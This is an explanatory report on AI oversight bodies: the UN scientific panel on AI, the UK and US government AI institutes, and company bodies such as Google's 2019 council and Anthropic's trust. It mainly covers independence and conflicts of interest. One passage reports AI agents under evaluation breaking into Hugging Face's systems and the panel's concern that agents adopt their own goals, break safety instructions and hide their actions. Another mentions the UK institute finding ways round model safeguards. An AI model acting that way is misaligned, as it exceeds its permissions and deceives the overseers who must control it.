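- Output: the panel writes one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it doesn't cover military AI.

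The resolution doesn't specify whether members can serve a second term, who can remove them, or how to fill an empty seat. It requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require those disclosures to be published and has no rule on recusal. A member who took a job at OpenAI halfway through the term would have to declare it but could apparently continue serving as before.

All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so the panel, like the EU's, risks losing its experience all at once. Governments may decide its future sooner, because the Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review planned for 2027, the year the panel's first full annual report is due. The resolution gives governments no way to dismiss a member over an unwelcome report, but they could decline to continue the panel. Hungary's parliament got rid of its first fiscal council in much the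 same way.

### The vote on the first members

The open call ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the telecommunications agency ITU, the educational and scientific agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

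When the list reached the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. This seems inconsistent with the resolution, which lets the panel summarise research but not regulate anything. The United States also said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Its complaint that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way" is stronger than the charge of overreach, because the Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats.

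Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. It cited his close links with Russian institutions and his work for a leading state-owned bank (he is a managing director at Sberbank). Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39 candidates. Voting on a single list prevents hostile governments from blocking individual candidates, but it also lets doubtful candidates through.

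The limit on nationality worked roughly as intended. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. But the limit doesn't restrict which country members work in. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows at least 11 people with posts at American universities or technology companies, including members from Iran, Latvia and Senegal. Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two members, the most that the limit on affiliation allows.

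### Why there is no council of governments

The best-known models for the panel are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. In both, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, line by line in the IPCC's case. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

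The AI panel has no plenary. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could give administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that doesn't specify how the panel should get its rules of procedure.

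According to Oweke, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must write the panel's rules and then apply them, so they would have to draft conflict-of-interest rules that bind themselves. When the members took their seats, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

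The climate panel's process gains political support, because governments can't easily dismiss a summary as biased after approving every line of it. But it also lets governments bargain over the wording, and it takes time. An assessment cycle lasts six or seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES. Oweke notes that approval of the climate summaries has become harder as the subject has grown more politicised.

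The AI panel can work faster, and it can say that no government edited its text. Yoshua Bengio, one of its co-chairs, defended this arrangement at a United Nations press conference on 1 July 2026. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. A reporter objected that the climate panel had spent years explaining the science to little effect. Bengio replied that governments have a separate forum for policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the panel presents its reports.

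The AI panel gives up commitment from governments. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the panel's members and has approved no summary that it could be held to. Line-by-line approval would still be a poor fit for frontier AI, since the models under discussion might be obsolete before governments agreed on a text. Governments could instead approve the panel's procedures and conflict rules but not its findings, which would give them some stake in the panel without letting them negotiate its conclusions.

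The reports still involve compromise, even without governments. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the Assembly that a report that 40 scientists must agree on drifts towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the preliminary report, "no member endorses every point", but Tucker and colleagues criticise it for smoothing over the disagreements instead of setting them out.

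Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own influence over the panel. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for donors and mandates, and that member states were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the office has its own policy mandate.

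### From first meeting to first brief

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It had four months to produce something for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.

At the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), held on 19 June, Bengio described how the panel worked. Members ranked and chose among seven working groups, on subjects from the economy to child safety. Members could also read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, dealt with urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

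The resolution does not provide pay for members' time, so they need an employer or a grant to support them. The panel also depends on donors for its meetings. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid in April, and Bengio asked the assembled governments to keep funding such retreats. The request is awkward because he heads a body that is supposed to be independent of those governments.

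The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. The incident showed an immediate failure of basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not accept uncertainty about that risk as evidence of safety.

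A body with the IPCC's procedures could not have reported on an incident within months. But thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. The panel also has no right of access to companies' models or records. Ressa had acknowledged in July that developers can see how their systems behave, while everyone else gets only what the developers choose to share.

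While governments were negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an even faster routine. Each working group would report twice a year and could publish preliminary drafts on its own approval. That would help the panel keep up with the technology, but five or six people would be publishing without the other members checking their work, so it would be more important to know who they are and who funds them.

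### The dispute over AI companies' funders

Four days after the brief came out, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation of the panel's independence. It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose technology the panel had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That acknowledgement does not show that the conflicts affected the panel's findings, and the brief on OpenAI's agents was unflattering to the company.

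At the June briefing, the European Union had already asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, since many members were affiliated with technology companies and AI laboratories. The EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal deliberations. Ressa had told the same meeting that the panel felt pulled by governments and by "a heavily industry-funded field", but had resisted. The UN's *FAQ* likewise relied on members serving in a personal capacity and on their duty to disclose.

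Outsiders could not check these assurances. In July Tucker and colleagues had found no published declarations of individual members' interests. Publishing declarations would have protected members as well as the public, because a member with a harmless grant could have pointed to an entry made months before a journalist asked about it.

"Ties to funders" can mean several things, and a rule that works well for salaries may be useless or very harmful when applied to grants. The clearest tie is direct pay, and four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). Recusal works badly for them because the annual report covers the whole industry. Even recusal from a brief on one company can be complicated. Microsoft, for example, develops AI and is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so its employee could have a conflict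 of interest in a brief on either company.

A ban on employees of these companies would remove four of the panel's 40 members, and the UN had more than 2,600 applicants who could replace them. The panel would lose some inside knowledge, but the resolution allows it to consult outside experts informally, so it could still question the same people. A broader ban on everyone who works for an organisation that builds AI models would be a mistake, because it would also exclude Leslie Teo, who leads the development of Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model at AI Singapore. He is one of the few members with that kind of experience outside the big American and Chinese companies.

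Grants from a developer's shareholders are harder to judge. A foundation whose wealth includes shares in an AI company gains if the company prospers, but it may fund a researcher because it is worried about the technology. A grant could therefore bias a researcher towards playing down the dangers or playing them up. Tucker and colleagues observed that the preliminary report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but said readers couldn't tell whether the emphasis reflected the evidence or the panel's composition.

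Banning such grants could exclude a large part of the field, since so much money for AI research comes from the industry and its investors. It would be better to publish each grant with the donor's name and the amount, and to limit how many members may depend on the same donor. The resolution already limits how many members may share an affiliation. If ten members had grants from one foundation, a ban would remove all ten, while a limit of four would remove six and keep some of the expertise the foundation had funded.

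The limit should apply within working groups too. Members choose their own group, and seven groups of roughly equal size would have five or six members each. If the four employees of American technology companies, who make up a tenth of the panel, all chose the same group, they would be a majority of the people drafting its chapter.

Shared affiliation is the weakest tie. A donor may support a member's university or institute without paying for any of the member's own work, or a member may sit on a board with someone who holds shares in a developer. Banning such ties would rule out people at many large universities, so someone has to review each case. The climate panel's test is whether a conflict could lead a reasonable person to question, discount or dismiss its work (IPCC, 2024). Its policy covers the leadership and the authors responsible for content, and a standing committee reviews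 their disclosures in confidence.

IAP, a network of science academies, goes further and rejects rigid standards altogether, arguing that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions that could look like conflicts. That is reasonable as long as someone trustworthy judges the conflicts. Tucker and colleagues proposed that the AI panel set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. At least some of its members should come from outside the panel. Otherwise, the panel's 40 members would be ruling on their colleagues and, in time, on themselves. The committee should also publish its reasons. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, so scientists are evidently willing to serve without confidentiality.

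### A report that depends on its chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers some of the same topics under very different rules. The British government commissioned him to do so after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

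Under the procedures published by the UK government, the chair makes the final decision on who writes the report, with advice from the secretariat. The secretariat also works with governments to form an international Expert Advisory Panel that comments on drafts, so governments can have a say through these advisers.

| | Climate panel | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
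| Who writes | Expert authors | The 40 members | A group that the chair selects |
| Role of governments | Help set questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Appoint members and hear their reports | Help form the advisory panel |
| Time for a full report | Six to seven years | One year | 14 months for the first |

Giving one scientist the final say makes it easier to finish on time and to keep successive editions consistent. But continuity then depends on that person instead of a term of office. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was its "unique relationship" with him as the report's chair. If he resigned or fell ill, the report would lose its leader and the contract would lose its main justification. The UN panel, by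 contrast, could elect another co-chair at its next meeting.

Kahl also notes that Bengio joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a project he leads. Each of these roles may be properly run, but the complaint is that nobody has shown that anyone checks them together. A single public register of all an expert's advisory posts and grants would show how the roles relate to one another, which separate declarations to each body will not.

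Because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, governments might mistake agreement between the two for confirmation from separate sources. A fixed term for the Safety Report's chair, with a deputy who already knows the work, would make the report less dependent on Bengio. Once someone else took over, governments would have something closer to a second opinion.

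## The UK and US government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026, test frontier models themselves, sometimes before release. The United Nations panel on AI, by contrast, has only the information developers choose to share. Both institutes are government offices with their own researchers. They can work with the intelligence services and use public money, but their governments can replace their leaders or change their tasks at any time.

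Neither office has a founding law. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and FedScoop notes that Congress has not formally authorised it. The British institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision |
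| Choice of director | Government, without a vote of MPs | Commerce Department, without a vote of the Senate |
| Protected tenure | None in law | None in law |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus part of a loan |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | No legal right, but it publishes some results | Officials halted reports on model reviews in June 2026 |

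The British budget figure is an estimate from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the American figure, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

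### From the AI Council to a testing institute

Britain had an advisory body, the AI Council, before it had an AI institute. The council began in 2019 and also had no basis in law. According to the UK government's *AI Council*, two secretaries of state confirmed its members, who came from universities, the public sector and companies including DeepMind.

In June 2023 Tony Blair, a former prime minister, and William Hague, a former leader of the opposition, called for the AI Council to be dissolved. They complained that the government's advisers had not noticed transformers, the design behind today's language models, or the language models themselves until ChatGPT made headlines. Carter reports in *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council* that the members' terms, which lasted up to three years, were running out. The government let them expire, and the council met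 for the last time on 21 June.

The criticism was partly unfair, since Google researchers had published the transformer design two years before the council existed. But one of the council's tasks was to look out for new technologies, and some of its members worked in the industry. Its other tasks included promoting the use of AI and tackling negative perceptions of it, which probably gave members little reason to raise an alarm. Members also only gave advice and did not test models.

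The taskforce that became the UK institute did its own research. The government announced it in April 2023 with £100 million and described it as a "startup inside government". It aimed to give public researchers the resources they would have at a leading AI company. By September it had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations, who together had more than 50 years of experience in frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. Its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

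Ordinary civil service salaries can't compete with those at AI companies, so the institute pays technical specialists an additional allowance. It also employs its researchers directly, whereas the Office for Budget Responsibility relies on analysts who remain in other departments. The institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

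There is some evidence that this worked. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that CAISI found. However, the companies chose what to list, and CAISI may have reported some findings only to other agencies.

Recruits from AI companies may have friends at their old employers or hope to go back. The same concern applies to political advisers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role while chairing a public research agency. A cooling-off period after staff leave the institute would address this concern better than a bar on hiring from developers, which would have kept out much of the original team.

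### The vice-chair's two roles

Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, BusinessCloud reported. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She would also take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

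The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, created this AI Taskforce in July 2026, when he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. It is separate from the earlier taskforce that became the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the new taskforce the job of leading AI strategy and pursuing AI's opportunities for growth and public services.

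Leung's double role probably increases the institute's influence. Someone who understands its tests can explain to the prime minister's staff what a worrying result means and how certain it is. CAISI had no comparable position when the US government restricted exports of Mythos and Fable in 2026. Its director reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities, and CAISI seems to have run its own tests. But Transformer reports that these tests had little effect on the decision, which the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders competed to influence.

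The drawback is that an assessor also helps shape policy that an assessment may call into question. Suppose the institute finds a weakness in a model that the taskforce wants hospitals to use. Leung might have advised on the hospital plan and then have a say in how prominently the institute reports the weakness. Even if she acts with complete integrity, outsiders can't tell whether a mild report reflects the evidence or a wish to protect the plan.

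Her earlier pair of jobs created a sharper conflict, because the chief technology officer is closer to the tests than a vice-chair is. The institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, took on a similar mix of duties in 2025 when he became interim director general for AI, responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

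The government could keep most of the benefit of Leung's double role by letting the director alone decide what the institute publishes. The vice-chair could recuse herself from discussions of results that bear on her advice to the taskforce. Publishing her term and duties, which were missing from the announcement, would also help.

### Should Britain put its institute into law?

While the UK institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, ministers told a Commons committee that they would put it on a statutory footing and consult on a law for the most powerful models, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*. Ministers later became less definite. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 about statutory powers for the institute, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's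 *AI Security Institute* (2025). In October, another minister gave much the same answer to a parliamentary question about binding regulatory functions.

Pressure for a law grew in 2026. In June a member of the House of Lords said the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that might reveal how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic still went ahead with the release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the speaker wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. A developer can therefore go ahead after a bad test result, but the release wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic may have fixed some of the problems first.

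In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, praised the government institute's technical skill but said that it depended on companies' cooperation and was not connected to regulatory action. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a separate regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ministers have argued that the government institute already supports regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and provides a deeper understanding of models before companies deploy them.

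A founding law could guarantee the institute's existence, protect its director's tenure, compel developers to provide access, or let the institute block a release. The first two would have few drawbacks and would limit what an unfriendly minister could do. Compulsory access would help when a developer refused to cooperate, but developers might volunteer less about matters the law didn't mention. A power to block releases would turn the institute from an adviser into a regulator, giving developers much more reason to hide problems from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal reduces that incentive by giving the power to a different body, provided the two bodies don't share all their information.

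The argument against any law is mostly about flexibility. The institute has changed its name, priorities and size quickly, so a statute that listed its tasks in 2023 might already need amending. That is a reason to keep the list of tasks short, but it doesn't weaken the case for protecting the director.

A law could also make the institute answer to Parliament. On 7 September 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. By early December 2026, the institute still had no law of its own.

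### Changes at the American centre

The Biden administration created the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute. It then changed repeatedly under President Trump:

- **June 2025:** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into CAISI. It was to be industry's main point of contact within the government, according to slides from NIST (2025).
- **July 2025:** The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions.
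- **April 2026:** Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. A Commerce Department official said it had decided to move in a different direction, and the department praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).
- **May 2026:** The department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
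- **June 2026:** Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, links this to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- **July 2026:** Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director as well.
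- **By November 2026:** The centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Officials had been asking its staff to report informally to a White House office.

Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If so, his ties to the company counted against him because the government disliked it, not because anyone feared he would favour it. This could make recruitment harder, since experts from frontier developers may now worry about losing the job over a former employer's dispute with the White House.

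The centre had also lost staff by November. The former officials who described the White House arrangement spoke anonymously to protect those who remained. In July the centre was still testing models and still had considerable expertise, including that of Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

The halt in publication was only partial. NIST lists newer assessments of Chinese models, a joint study with the British institute and draft guidance on evaluations, open for comment until February 2027. The restriction seems to have mainly limited what the public could learn about American models, though it may also have narrowed the assessments of Chinese ones. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also asked Lutnick to explain the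 changes of leadership and the missing web page.

Some people see advantages in reporting to the White House, including more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needed influence during the dispute over Mythos. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The informality of the arrangement makes this risk worse because outsiders can't see who asked for a change, whereas the British vice-chair's double role is public.

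The centre's official tasks could also conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must evaluate American systems for security risks and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. A critical evaluation could help a foreign government justify rules that the centre is supposed to oppose.

### What Congress has proposed

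Members of both parties want to establish the centre in law, and in June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so (Roll Call, 2026). Transformer argues that such a law would help insulate the centre from political influence. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but it gives the centre's leadership and findings almost no protection.

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The bill sets no term and no grounds for dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations, but could not release information from a company without its consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate, but the consent requirement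 would also let a developer keep the most damaging details out of a public report.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the 2026 appropriation. The secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The section would expire after five years, so the centre would need Congress's support again by then.

One provision would give the director more influence by requiring the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy and by letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Under this provision, the officials who handled the Mythos dispute would have had to include the centre's director in any formal process, though they could still have ignored the centre's advice.

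### Could Congress protect the director from dismissal?

The Supreme Court has made it much harder for Congress to protect officials from removal by the president. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress could not require the president to have cause for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

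The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. An agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing. On the same day, the court upheld protection from dismissal at will for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

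If Congress created an AI commission that could stop a company from releasing a model, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. It is less clear whether Congress could protect a purely advisory director from dismissal at will. A director appointed by the commerce secretary would probably be an "inferior officer", an official who works under someone who reports to the president. The Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. Before *Slaughter*, it also recognised an exception to the president's removal power for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

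The House bill denies the director any power to regulate or enforce, which would help defend tenure protection in court. But the director would run an office and decide what it evaluates, and a judge might call that administrative authority. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still protect inferior officers, or whether the president can dismiss them directly. Congress could try protecting the director's tenure, but it would be unwise to rely on that protection. Giving the centre more power over developers would weaken the legal case for protecting its director.

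The Congressional Research Service describes other ways to limit a president's influence. Congress could require the Senate to confirm appointees, which would affect who is appointed but not how long they serve. It could also require a minimum number of members for a commission to act. This makes sense for a regulator, since the agency can't act if the president dismisses too many members. It could backfire for an advisory panel, because a president who dislikes the panel's advice may want it to stop giving any.

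Procedural rules look more useful. The court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies. A law could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, leaving out dangerous details, and to tell Congress whenever officials delay one. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would have the same duty to publish.

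Congress could also place a panel outside the executive branch, as it did with its fiscal council, the Congressional Budget Office. Such a panel would be better protected from the president but might struggle to get secret information from agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that the Commerce Department would sponsor. Outside organisations run such centres under contract, so the president would not appoint or dismiss the director, although the department could decline to renew the contract.

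The British Parliament faces no equivalent obstacle. It already requires MPs' consent before a chancellor can dismiss one of the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasters, and it could give the AI institute's director the same protection.

### What a place inside government buys

Being inside government helps most when tests involve secrets. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may need to compare the model's answers with classified information, which outside academics usually can't see. The British institute works with the national security community, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director from 2025 to 2026, came from GCHQ. The American centre coordinates with the defence department and the intelligence agencies, though its current mandate covers only unclassified evaluations.

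Developers may also find it easier to trust a government office with an unreleased model, because it can protect secrets and has no product to sell. But the government then has a say in what the office studies and publishes. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure.

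Narrowing an office's mandate to security risks doesn't necessarily make it less useful, because those risks are serious. But the office can't easily study a danger that its minister has removed from its mandate, and readers may not know whether it looked for that danger and found nothing or didn't look at all.

Britain's record of continuity is better, but its institute has still had three directors since September 2023. Ilott served for almost two years and Beaumont for about one, before Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. The institute has also moved between departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of the AI institute's old department a mistake that would make coordination harder.

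Still, each change of director kept some knowledge within government. Ilott's next job included responsibility for the institute, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had helped to set the institute up under a Conservative government and became its director under a Labour one. He had also worked for a Conservative minister and for the campaign to leave the European Union (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), which suggests that the government was not looking only for political allies.

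The American centre had two directors and an acting director between April and July 2026, and by 8 November it had gone more than three months without a permanent head. Raman, the acting director, knows how NIST works, and in May the Senate confirmed him as its head (ANSI, 2026). But he has to run all of NIST while also leading the centre.

Neither institute has legal protection, so that can't explain the difference between the two countries. Britain's institute has had more money, a larger staff and ministers from both main parties who wanted it to succeed. A prime minister who didn't support it could replace its director and stop its reports without Parliament's approval.

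## Oversight bodies created by AI companies

British ministers can replace the head of the UK's AI institute, but the developers whose models it tests can't. A company that sets up its own oversight body decides, at least at first, who joins, what they see and how long the body lasts. Google closed its 2019 advisory council nine days after announcing it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given their oversight bodies powers that the British and American institutes lack. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release.

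### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to advise on difficult questions about the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Five of the eight members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, Bubacarr Bah, Joanna Bryson, De Kai and Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

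More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Acquisti withdrew, saying the council was not the right forum for his work. Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

Google had published no criteria for choosing members. A rule requiring technical expertise would have excluded James. If Google wanted a range of political opinion, it could have said so and defended her seat on that ground. Without published criteria, it had no good argument for keeping or removing her.

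The council's mandate was also unclear. A panel that gives technical advice on facial recognition needs different people from one that represents public opinion, and the council seemed to be a mix of the two. The EU avoids this problem by keeping its scientific panel separate from its forum for companies and campaigners.

Members were to serve until the end of 2019 and meet four times, but they had no protected tenure. Dismissing James would have shown that a petition could unseat a member, while keeping her might have led more members to resign. Google avoided the choice by closing the council, which no law or contract prevented. Better rules might not have saved the council, since Google could have closed one with six-year terms just as quickly. But written membership criteria would probably have led Google to choose different members, or at least to expect the dispute.

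### How Anthropic's trustees choose their successors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In most such companies, shareholders still elect all the directors. Anthropic created its trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors.

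Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets out the trust's original rules. The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic has since said they do so "in consultation with Anthropic".

When sitting members choose new ones, neither managers nor investors can fill the body with allies. But members may choose people like themselves, and Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the trust that was meant to check it. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the selection of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

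The one-year terms are much shorter than those of fiscal councils, but trustees can serve again. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since the trust began. The drawback is that each trustee needs colleagues' support every year, so a majority could get rid of a dissenter within months without giving a reason. Longer, staggered terms would make this harder.

The other four original trustees have gone. By late October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the trust had four members:

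- Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. The original five included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, but none of these four had made a career in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Trustees don't test models themselves, so they need less technical knowledge than members of a testing panel, but they still have to know which board candidates could recognise a dangerous model.

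Trustees can't own shares in Anthropic, a sensible rule that excludes little expertise, but the rule doesn't cover jobs they later take at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to please management, much as a shareholder does, though there is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient. Evidently no cooling-off period prevented his move, and the trust would do well to adopt one.

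### How the trust elects directors

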